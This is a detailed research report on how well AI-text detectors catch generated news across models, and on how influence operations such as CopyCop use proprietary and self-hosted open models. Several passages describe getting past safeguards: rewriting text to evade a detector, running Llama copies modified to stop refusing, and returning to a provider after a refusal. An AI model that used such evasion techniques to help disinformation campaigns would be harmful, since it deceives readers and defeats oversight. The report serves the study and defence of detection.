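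In the one-marker example, a detector trained on the new model would easily catch the old one, because the new model's use of the marker falls between that of people and the old model. The o4-mini detector's 96% on GPT-4.1 fits this example, but its 56% on GPT-3.5 Turbo does not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's text must differ from human writing in other ways, which the detector did not learn from o4-mini's text.

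David found a similar result for Anthropic's models, which it tested only on academic writing and stories. Detectors trained on either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 4 Sonnet caught about 90% of the other model's text. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of the text from Claude 4 Sonnet, released a year later, and one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of the text from Claude 3 Opus.

He did not test a detector trained on one company's models on text from the other's. He did train detectors on text pooled from several models, using a larger encoder and allowing only 0.1% false positives. The detector trained on OpenAI's models caught 73% of GPT-4o's text on average, while the one trained on both companies' models caught 38%. He suggests that more varied data introduces conflicting signals. But each figure averages only three training runs, and the combined detector's results ranged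 from 8% to 90%, so the gap could be due to chance.

Ren and colleagues compared models across companies in their single-sentence experiment. For each pair of models, they measured how often a simple classifier confused one model's sentences with the other's. The more often it confused them, the better a detector trained on one model caught the other, with a correlation of 0.755. Five models give only ten pairs, and the researchers call the analysis suggestive. In a separate test on RAID, a public benchmark, a detector trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.99 on MPT, a later open model that also only continues a text, and 0.91 on the version of MPT tuned for conversation.

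A detector can therefore do well on an unseen generator that resembles the ones it was trained on. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, left each of four generators out of training in turn. The detectors still caught at least 94.4% of the left-out generator's text at a threshold set for 1% false positives, but they had trouble with models built specifically for Kazakh. Each result for a left-out generator comes from a single training run, and the study found single runs unstable at such a strict threshold.

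### When the scoring model falls behind

A zero-shot detector has no training examples to go out of date, but it does depend on a scoring model. If *G* is the generator and *Q* the scoring model, then over many long texts:

average log-perplexity = entropy of *G* + divergence of *G* from *Q*

Entropy here is how unpredictable the generator's text is to the generator itself, per token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprise that arises because the scoring model, *Q*, gives the tokens different probabilities. It is zero when the scoring model is the generator. Suppose that human articles average 3.0 and the generator's entropy is 2.0. When the generator scores its own text, that text averages 1.0 below the human articles. When a model that diverges from the generator by 0.6 scores the same text, the average rises to 2.6 and the gap shrinks to 0.4.

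*DivScore* (2025) shows formally that any detector whose score depends only on a text's likelihood weakens as human and machine text come closer to diverging equally from the scoring model. *When Detection Fails* (2025), which tested social media posts, found that such scores typically separate human from machine text best when they are computed with the generator itself. Outsiders usually cannot do this with proprietary models, so they score with an open model instead. Unless they replace that model, each new release may take the generators further from it.

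David compared his trained detectors with Binoculars, which scores text with a pair of open models. These are the detection rates for news at 1% false positives.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, detection rate | 41% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Binoculars, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Trained RoBERTa, detection rate | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

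The comparison favours RoBERTa, which had trained on each model's own output. Still, it shows that the newer models' news remained easy to tell from human news, even though Binoculars no longer measured the difference well. David suggests that Binoculars did better on GPT-3.5 because that model resembles the Falcon models Binoculars uses for scoring, and also that newer models write more like people. Both explanations may be true.

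A few unusual human articles can leave a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 but a detection rate of 1%. If 3 human articles in 100 look more machine-like than every generated article, and the other 97 look less machine-like than any generated article, the AUROC is exactly 0.97. A threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human articles then catches no generated ones.

### Thresholds set in advance

Sometimes the score still works and only the threshold is wrong. In sports reports, for example, everyone might use the first marker more, so that people average 5 and the old model 11. A threshold of 5 would then flag half of the human reports, while a threshold of 8 would separate the two groups as well as ever. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of disaster posts on social media, tests separately for a bad threshold and for a score that no longer ranks machine text above human text. It does not reuse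 the published Binoculars threshold with other scoring models, because that number fits only the original pair of models.

People who run a detector can rarely correct its threshold in time, because choosing a new one requires texts of the new kind whose authorship is known. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) assumes that such labels are missing in ordinary use, so it sets one threshold per detector and keeps it for every later test. Using a single threshold can greatly reduce accuracy. *READER* (2026) compared a new detector with older ones, giving the older ones the best possible thresholds, chosen using the correct labels. The older detectors' accuracy was 20 to 40 points below the new detector's with one threshold for all kinds of text, and 5 to 15 points below with a separate threshold for each kind.

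Moving the threshold doesn't always help. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on nine of ten kinds of text from a benchmark called MAGE and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten kinds with the same generators throughout. The detectors gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60%) a machine score of 0.95 or higher. They did worst on news. When BBC articles were the unseen kind, AUROC was 0.83, and even a threshold reset to flag 1% of the human articles caught only 27% of the generated ones.

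A new kind of article, unlike a new generator, can multiply a detector's mistakes on human articles. It can also reduce accuracy more than a new generator does. On a benchmark of academic text, Shen and colleagues tested how accurately a detector sorted texts into human, machine and mixed. Accuracy fell from 94% to 93% when the generators were new, and to 73% on language-test essays by familiar generators.

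### The detector moves first

Detectors of every kind are at a disadvantage because they have to commit first. Ren and colleagues call the detector a Stackelberg leader, the game theory term for a player who moves first and whose move the others can then answer. A released detector stays the same until its next update, and in the meantime anyone can check a text against it and revise. Pangram's detection rate on scientific abstracts fell from 96% to 27% when the researchers had the text rewritten specifically to get past it. They also trained their own detector over three rounds on all the earlier rewritten text, and even after that it caught only 49% of the newest rewrites in the last round.

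The same order of events also puts detectors behind when nobody is trying to evade them, as happened with GPT-5.4. A detector's makers cannot learn of its misses from the texts customers submit, because those texts arrive without labels showing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Human writing also changes, which produces the opposite error. Verified human text from after 2022 is scarce, so Ren and colleagues simulated the problem with older material. They supposed that language models had spread just after 2010, leaving developers with no reliable human writing from later years. They fitted a widely used method, which estimates the machine-written share of a collection from its word frequencies, on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to human abstracts from later years. The estimated share of generated sentences rose from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020, although the true figure for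 2020 was close to zero.

Detectors that judge one sentence at a time also became less accurate on newer human writing. A DistilBERT detector trained on 2010 text wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020, while its scores on machine text hardly changed. Larger detectors may lose less accuracy over time, and news may change faster or more slowly than scientific abstracts.

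Detector developers can generate fresh machine text whenever a new model appears, but they have no comparable supply of fresh human text. Much of what people publish now may be partly generated, and people also pick up habits from the machine text they read. The only remedy Ren and colleagues know of is paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI, but they note that commissioned writing also differs from ordinary writing.

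## Is news from GPT-4 harder to detect than news from open models such as Vicuna?

In 2023, whether GPT-4's news was harder to detect than Vicuna's depended on the detector. Detectors trained on news by ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Vicuna recognised articles by both GPT-4 and Vicuna almost perfectly. Several older or commercial detectors did no better than chance on GPT-4, but some of these did very well on Vicuna. The main evidence comes from two experiments by researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava and their colleagues.

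### Training and testing on the same generator

The first experiment, an eleven-language test by Macko and colleagues, used eight generators. Three were proprietary OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. The other five were open. Meta had trained LLaMA-65B and OPT-66B only to continue a text, and had also tuned the small OPT-IML-Max-1.3B to follow instructions. Other groups had made Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-LoRA-30B by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. The instruction-following models were asked to write a news article for a real headline, while the others were given only the headline to continue.

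The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models as detectors. They trained versions of each model on one generator or all eight, using articles in English, Spanish, Russian or all three, which produced 315 detectors. A typical detector for one generator and one language was trained on about 1,000 human and 1,000 generated articles. The test set had about 300 of each for every language and generator.

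The table gives results for one of the seven, XLM-RoBERTa, trained and tested on articles from the same generator and in the same language. The score is again macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Generator | Access | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ChatGPT | Proprietary | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Proprietary | 0.99 | 0.94 |
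| Vicuna-13B | Open | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Alpaca-LoRA-30B | Open | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA-65B | Open | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| OPT-66B | Open | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| OPT-IML-Max-1.3B | Open | 0.94 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 and Vicuna were about equally easy to detect. The hardest English articles to detect came from LLaMA and OPT-66B, two open models less capable than GPT-4. Neither was tuned to follow instructions, so their English probably stayed closer to their web training data. In Russian, the same two models were among the easiest to detect, perhaps because they were trained on much less Russian and wrote it worse.

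Language mattered more than the choice between GPT-4 and Vicuna. Multilingual detectors trained on English averaged 0.93 on English articles but 0.69 on the other ten languages. Training on Spanish worked better than training on English, even for detecting German and Dutch articles, though both languages are closer to English. The best of the 315 detectors, trained on all eight generators and all three training languages, missed 3.5% of the generated articles but wrongly flagged 26% of the human ones.

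### Training on one generator, testing on another

The same experiment shows how well detectors trained on GPT-4 articles recognise Vicuna articles, and vice versa. Each figure below is the average macro-F1 of the seven detectors after training on English articles by the generator in the first column. The test set has about as many human articles as generated ones, so a detector that labels every article the same scores 0.33, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

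| Trained on | Tested on GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Vicuna | Alpaca | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| ChatGPT | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Vicuna | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Alpaca | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

These scores are far below those in the first table because the test articles are in all eleven languages, while the detectors were trained only on English. The scores are useful for comparing generators, but not for estimating how well an English-language newsroom's detector would work.

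Detectors trained on news from GPT-4 scored 0.09 lower when tested on Vicuna, whereas detectors trained on Vicuna scored no lower when tested on GPT-4. Results varied widely among the seven detectors, with standard deviations of up to 0.17, but the direction was fairly consistent. All seven GPT-4 detectors did worse on Vicuna than on GPT-4, and five of the seven Vicuna detectors did better on GPT-4 than on Vicuna. With Spanish or Russian training articles, both groups scored lower on the other generator, but the GPT-4 detectors dropped more (0.08 in Spanish and 0.07 in Russian, against 0.05 in each language for the Vicuna detectors).

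A developer who could train a detector on only one of the two generators therefore had slightly more to gain from Vicuna, which was also cheaper to sample. Neither choice helped detect LLaMA's articles, on which the GPT-4 detectors scored 0.39, worse than guessing.

### Fake news from ten models

The second experiment, in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023), used 20 false narratives that fact-checkers had already examined, on subjects such as vaccines, the war in Ukraine and American elections. The researchers had each of ten models write six news articles supporting each narrative, three from a title alone and three from a title and a summary, for a total of 1,200 articles.

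Open models were not consistently more or less willing than proprietary ones to write these articles. Human annotators read the output of seven of the ten models. Falcon, an open model, refused 35 of its 120 requests and added disclaimers to 11 other articles. ChatGPT refused three requests and added 12 disclaimers. The open model Vicuna and the three proprietary GPT-3 models refused nothing. GPT-4 annotated the output of the other three models and counted 42 refusals by Llama 2, one by GPT-4 itself and none by Mistral. Its counts are rough. On Falcon's output, it found 17 refusals and 52 disclaimers, while the human annotators found 35 and 11.

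The researchers mixed all 1,200 texts with 73 human-written fake news articles about the same narratives and ran 13 detectors on them. Five were ELECTRA encoders from the first experiment, each trained on English news from one generator. On the full collection, the versions trained on ChatGPT, Vicuna and GPT-4 had AUROCs of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.93. The version trained on OPT-IML had an AUROC of 0.25, although its macro-F1 was 0.98 on English news generated by OPT-IML. OpenAI's 2019 detector had an AUROC of 0.68, and Grover had 0.59.

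The results for each generator show where the older detectors made errors. The first three columns cover proprietary models and the last three cover open models.

| Detector | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-3 Babbage | Vicuna 33B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA trained on ChatGPT news | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ELECTRA trained on Vicuna news | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
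| ELECTRA trained on GPT-4 news | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPTZero | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ZeroGPT | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI detector (2019) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Grover (2019) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

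Grover's AUROC on ChatGPT is 0.10, far worse than chance, but its average over ten generators is 0.59 because it scores well on weak models such as Babbage.

For the ELECTRA detectors trained on recent news, GPT-4's articles were at most 0.04 harder to detect than Vicuna's. For the other detectors, the gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. Training data probably explains much of this gap. Vykopal and colleagues report that ZeroGPT's makers trained it on text from LLaMA and Vicuna, among others, but not on text from ChatGPT or GPT-4. ZeroGPT separated Vicuna's articles from human ones almost perfectly but did no better than chance on GPT-4's. The RoBERTa detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions, and it had trouble even with ChatGPT's news. GPT-4's news still has detectable features, as the first three rows show.

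Cost was no obstacle to sampling a proprietary model. The researchers estimated that generating all 1,200 articles through ChatGPT would have cost about $10.

The experiment's main weakness is its set of 73 human articles. A single human article that outscored every generated one would lower the AUROC by 0.014, so a difference of 0.03 between GPT-4 and Vicuna could come from two or three articles, though the gaps of 0.3 and more are far too large for that. The sample is also too small to test a strict threshold, because wrongly flagging one article already gives a false-positive rate of 1.4%. All the human articles were fake news, many from conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, and they averaged 883 words, compared with about 380 for GPT-4 and Vicuna. A detector may respond to those differences as well as to authorship.

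Two design choices make the open models hard to compare with the proprietary ones. The test included refusals, which look nothing like news and may be easy to spot, so Llama 2's scores partly reflect how well detectors spot refusals. The researchers also limited the open models to a short list of likely candidates for each next word, but left most of OpenAI's settings at their defaults. This limit changes how predictable the text is, which many detectors measure.

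### Did Vicuna inherit ChatGPT's style?

LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. If Vicuna picked up ChatGPT's writing style from them, a detector that learns to recognise one model's text should also recognise the other's. That would explain the close results for GPT-4 and Vicuna.

Macko and colleagues compared how their detectors scored on each pair of generators. Detectors that did well on ChatGPT also tended to do well on Vicuna, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.88 between GPT-4 and Vicuna, but −0.22 between Vicuna and LLaMA. Fine-tuning must have moved Vicuna into the group with ChatGPT and GPT-4, because Vicuna has LLaMA's architecture and started from LLaMA's weights. The researchers suggested that similar architectures might explain the grouping, but that cannot be right for Vicuna.

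In all three training languages, detectors trained on Vicuna did better on LLaMA's articles than detectors trained on GPT-4 did. Vicuna's writing still seems to share some features with LLaMA's, which may also be why detectors trained on GPT-4 lost accuracy on Vicuna's articles.

Copying ChatGPT may not have been necessary, though. Every generator in Vicuna's group follows instructions, and the two open ones, Vicuna and Alpaca, both learned to do so from the output of OpenAI's models. We therefore cannot use this collection to separate the effect of imitating OpenAI's models from the effect of learning to follow instructions. OPT-IML, which Meta tuned on other material, may not provide that comparison either, because Vykopal and colleagues found that a larger version of it often ignored the instruction and just continued the prompt.

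*Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests detectors trained on human and ChatGPT answers to questions. Without further training, they were run on text from five open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and TinyLlama but not Vicuna. A RoBERTa detector had AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five when the questions came from the same collection as its training data. The chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned largely with examples from its own annotators, was the easiest to detect overall. Switching to a different collection of questions hurt detection far more than switching to a new generator, reducing another detector's AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.61.

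Other 2026 results show that such models share only part of their style. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026), classifiers that use countable language features scored higher on OpenAI's models after training on other developers' models than after training on OpenAI's text alone, as would be expected if OpenAI's models share their markers with many others. But *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports that detectors trained on two open models, Qwen and Solar, did poorly on a third, Llama, and links the loss partly to differences in how often the models use the past tense and the pronoun "it". The Vicuna conversations therefore explain part of the carry-over from ChatGPT, and a common chat style probably explains most of the rest.

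### Openness, quality or release date?

Openness by itself explains little of the gap. In the experiment with false stories, the widest differences were within the proprietary group, where OpenAI's 2019 detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on GPT-3 Babbage and 0.22 on GPT-4. Results on news from models of 2023 and 2024 are similar. *DetectZoo* (2026) includes tests on XSum, a collection built from BBC articles, with two proprietary and four small open generators. The zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.73 on ChatGPT and 0.60 on GPT-4o, while its scores on the open models ranged from 0.55 for a DeepSeek model to 0.82 for Llama 3. The detector ImBD, which adapts its scoring model to machine-written style, scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on all six. Its score was lowest on GPT-4o, but only 0.01 lower than on Qwen2, an open model that has 7 billion weights and runs on a single graphics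 card.

A generator's release date alone is a poor predictor of how hard its text is to detect. Mistral 7B was the newest of the ten models that Vykopal and colleagues tested, and its text was the easiest for almost every older detector to catch. It matters more whether the detector's makers had similar text to train it on. In an extreme case, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested one of the best detectors on the RAID benchmark, whose generators date from 2023 or earlier. At a false-positive rate of 5%, that detector caught none of the generated articles, which came from the proprietary models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, according to *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025). David's RoBERTa detectors did not have this problem, having been trained on output from the same OpenAI models that wrote their test articles.

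Writing quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among the three GPT-3 models in the false-story experiment, the larger ones wrote better-formed articles, and Grover's AUROC fell from 0.86 on Babbage and 0.87 on Curie to 0.43 on Davinci, the largest. But Davinci was also the newest and had received more tuning, so size was not the only difference. The quality that readers perceive also doesn't reliably predict how hard articles are to detect. The annotators rated Vicuna among the most convincing writers of fake news, yet GPTZero and ZeroGPT detected its articles with almost no difficulty. Readers do not notice much difference between generators. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements on articles by people and by six models. They could not reliably tell generated news from human news for any of the six, including open models with only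 7 billion weights.

Comparisons that include the models of 2026 mostly use text other than news. They show that closed models are somewhat harder to detect than open ones, though this depends on the detector. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) describes a detector that scores text with a small open model, Qwen2-0.5B. Its AUROC differed by 3 to 7 points between four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and two open ones, GLM-5.0 and Kimi K2.5. The paper attributes this small gap to having no access to the closed models' own probabilities, which implies that the closed models were harder to detect.

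In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the stylistic features that separated open models' text from human text also separated the text of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, but their usefulness varied by model. Variety of vocabulary was the most useful feature for Gemini but only the fourth most useful for GPT-5.4 mini, whose text differed from human text more in readability and in its share of vowels and consonants. A detector that relied only on the features typical of one generator could lose much of its accuracy on the other.

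Proprietary models are also usually the stronger and newer ones in these tests, which makes the three explanations difficult to separate. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 generators by how hard they were to detect. The easiest was Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and the hardest was Claude Opus 4.7, a proprietary one from 2026. The clearest sign that the gap is largely due to the detector comes from scientific prose. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) found that an existing detector caught about half of the passages by open models and a quarter of those by frontier models, while the paper's own detector, trained on scientific papers, caught 92% of both.

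## What changes when the generator is an open model that anyone can run?

Openness made little difference to how easily a well-trained detector recognised news written by GPT-4 and Vicuna, but it matters much more when someone misuses the generator. Anyone who writes fake news with GPT-4 has to send every request to OpenAI, which can refuse or record it, close the account, watermark the text or withdraw the model. LMSYS, which released Vicuna, can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model and runs it on their own machine.

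### What a provider can see and stop

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) relied heavily on the company's own records. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian group used seven invented journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), and nearly 100 articles appeared under false names.

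An authorship detector would have been of little use against the Russian group. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local staff who did not know whom they worked for. The operators did make fake leaked documents with ChatGPT. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write progress reports for their superiors, so OpenAI could read the operators' own account of the campaign.

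OpenAI then looked for public traces of the campaigns and found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The scale has six steps and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. At the fifth step, prominent people repeat its message.

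A provider's records can also show whether its model wrote a text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four accounts that used its model Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output with what the outlets published, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and copy that went out on air. Such a match is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but only the provider can look for one, and it has no such records when someone runs a model on a private server.

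Refusing requests seems to achieve less when anyone can run an open model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI would not have known that the campaign had gone ahead if the user had not come back. Other reports from this user mention local copies of the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had used them. The campaign had little effect, and its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

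A ban comes after the misuse, sometimes long after. Anthropic closed an account that had supplied some 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The network ran for at least eleven weeks, since the sites were publishing near-identical articles by 11 September 2025 and Anthropic's report covers only activity it disrupted from December onwards. Anthropic says it acted early, before the network could build a real audience, but the ban may not explain the small audience, because Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. In another case, a Russian operation that supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic, Anthropic identified the account only after outside investigators sent a tip.

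These reports cannot show whether propagandists prefer proprietary or open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only their own customers. An operation that runs its own model is discovered only if outsiders investigate it.

### CopyCop

Outside investigators uncovered CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. The security company Recorded Future published the first findings in May 2024, when the network was using AI to rewrite and translate mainstream reporting and was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month (Alliance for Securing Democracy, *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*). Recorded Future connected the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who has acknowledged owning some related sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

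By September 2025 the CopyCop network had added more than 300 sites that year, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At least 141 of them posed as French news outlets. The company attributed new sites to CopyCop when they shared servers or registration details with sites it had already identified. It judged that Dougan very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

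Three kinds of evidence suggest that CopyCop now writes with open models on its own servers:

- Some published articles still contained remarks that the model had addressed to its operator. In one, the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
- A server with ties to Dougan hosted a login page for software that people commonly use to chat with self-hosted models.
- Dougan complained at a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. That June he told French media that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script that calls software for doing so.

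Recorded Future rates self-hosting as "very likely", which means a probability of 80% to 95% under the American intelligence standard it follows. It is less sure which model the network uses. It names two copies of Llama 3, modified to stop refusing requests, as likely candidates, largely because they are the most popular copies that roughly fit Dougan's description and the January 2023 date. A less popular copy could fit just as well. Dougan also said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train on, so the network may be using a version that exists nowhere else.

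The audience for the generated articles was probably small. Of 35 sites that CopyCop aimed at American readers, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, which made them look like working newsrooms. CopyCop reached large audiences with fabricated scandals, often built on deepfake videos or fake interviews, which pro-Russian influencers spread. Recorded Future says these stories routinely reach the third and fourth steps of the Breakout Scale and have occasionally reached the fifth.

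An invented "exclusive" about Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine ended with a model's note about how it had rewritten the text, yet two other pro-Russian networks still spread the story. Recorded Future suggests that such notes keep appearing because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Readers can spot these notes without a detector, but only when the publisher fails to remove them.

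### Italian news from a modified Llama

Nobody outside CopyCop can run its model, so the best evidence on how well detectors handle a private copy comes from researchers who made their own. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, fine-tuned Meta's first Llama, which had learned mostly from English text, on about 40,000 Italian news articles. They showed native Italian speakers the opening of a real article followed by a continuation, and asked whether a machine had written the continuation. Humans had written half of the continuations. The researchers averaged the readers' ratings for each text before scoring it.

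| Generator | Readers' accuracy before Italian fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion weights | 83% | 70% |
| Llama, 65 billion weights | 74% | 64% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Before fine-tuning, the models sometimes switched to English mid-article, which revealed that a machine had written the text. Readers judged continuations of a real article's first 30 tokens, so the results might differ for articles that a model wrote from a headline alone.

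DetectGPT, the zero-shot method that compares a passage with reworded versions, did better than the readers, with about 80% accuracy on the fine-tuned 65-billion-parameter model. But the researchers set its threshold at the median score, which works only if half of the texts are known to be generated. They also computed the probabilities with the generator itself, which a newsroom can't do when the model runs on someone else's server.

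They therefore tested substitutes. They fine-tuned three newer open models on the full Italian collection and used them as generators. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same models on only 3,981 articles, about 3% as many, to compute DetectGPT's probabilities. The table shows the AUROC for each pairing of generator and substitute.

| Model that computes the probabilities | News by Llama 2 13B | News by Llama 2 7B | News by Mistral 7B |
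|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B, lightly tuned | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, lightly tuned | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B, lightly tuned | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

A substitute model detected the text almost as well as the generator itself when both started from the same base model. With any other base, it did little better than chance, even when both bases were versions of Llama 2. So whoever runs the detector must know which base model the site uses. Averaging the scores of all three substitutes raised the AUROC only to between 0.66 and 0.73, and a real investigator would face dozens of possible base models.

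Trained detectors can work without the generator's probabilities, but they require many of its articles. With 8,000 training examples, half of them generated, detectors built on XLM-RoBERTa were 84% to 92% accurate. Accuracy was 81% to 86% with 4,000 examples, and below 56% for most detectors with 2,000. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that there was no practical way to detect real sites that publish machine-generated news.

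That conclusion is from 2024 and covers only the methods they tried. In 2026, Desai and colleagues tested frontier models that judge a single text without needing the generator's probabilities or a set of its articles. Such models might do better on Italian news from a private copy of an open model, but Desai and colleagues tested them on other documents, so we can't tell from their results.

### What detector makers lose and keep

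Detector makers can buy samples from a new proprietary model on the day it is released. Pangram published its test of GPT-5.4 the day after the launch. A private copy of an open model has no public release date from which to measure the detection lag, and its maker sells no access. Detector makers can learn what it writes only from articles that somebody has already traced to it.

A large operation may publish enough articles to train a detector. Puccetti and colleagues' detectors began to work with about 2,000 generated articles, and at its 2024 rate CopyCop published that many in a little over three days. The French agency's network averaged fewer than 450 articles in each language. The samples also arrive only after investigators have linked a site to a network, when an editor can already distrust everything on it without running a detector. A detector trained on those articles is mainly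 useful for finding the same model's work on sites that nobody has linked yet.

Yu and colleagues tested modified copies of Llama 2 that ranged from slightly easier to detect than the original to much harder, so it is hard to predict how a modification will affect a detector. The researchers could measure the effect because those copies were public, but a detector's maker would not know that the detection rate had fallen on a private copy.

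Unmodified open models are easier for detector developers to study than proprietary ones. Anyone who has kept a copy of Vicuna's weights can generate as many articles as a detector needs, in any language and at any time, and can get the exact probabilities that a zero-shot method requires. OpenAI never offered outsiders the same access to GPT-4. Once a provider withdraws a version, researchers can reuse the samples they saved but can't make more. A provider can also change a proprietary model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while the original version of an open model remains available after someone makes a modified copy.

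Watermarking could in principle cover both open and closed models. Puccetti and colleagues note that most open models carry no watermark, and that anyone running a fake news site would probably try to remove one. They propose that regulators require developers to watermark models before releasing or selling them, ideally in the weights, and that a public tool check texts against all known watermarks. They accept that some operators would still get round the requirement, but expect this to cost more. The rule would not affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

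Puccetti and colleagues kept their fine-tuned Italian models private because these were best suited to running fake news sites, but offered them to researchers on request. Instead, they published 15,000 generated passages, enough to train a detector for those particular models. Grover's makers, by contrast, had urged developers to publish strong generators.

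## Do classifiers that judge whether news is true still work on generated articles?

A fake-news classifier is usually an encoder such as RoBERTa trained on articles labelled true or false. These classifiers still work on some generated articles, but their verdicts often depend more on the wording than on the facts. One classifier can label an accurate article false because ChatGPT reworded it, and another can label a false article true because Claude reworded it. Systems that look up evidence work better on generated articles when evidence is available.

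### Machine style as a sign of falsehood

In the best-known demonstration, *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) built two collections, GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, named after fact-checking sites for celebrity gossip and politics. They gave ChatGPT the headlines and descriptions of several thousand false articles written by people and had it write its own version of each. They then trained ten classifiers, a large and a small version of each of five encoders, on true articles by people and on fakes, half by people and half by ChatGPT.

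On GossipCop++, the large RoBERTa classifier caught 99.9% of the fake articles written by ChatGPT but only 78% of those written by people. The other nine classifiers caught at least 97.9% of ChatGPT's fake articles and 56% to 72% of the human-written ones. From these figures alone, generated fake news seems easier to catch than human-written fake news.

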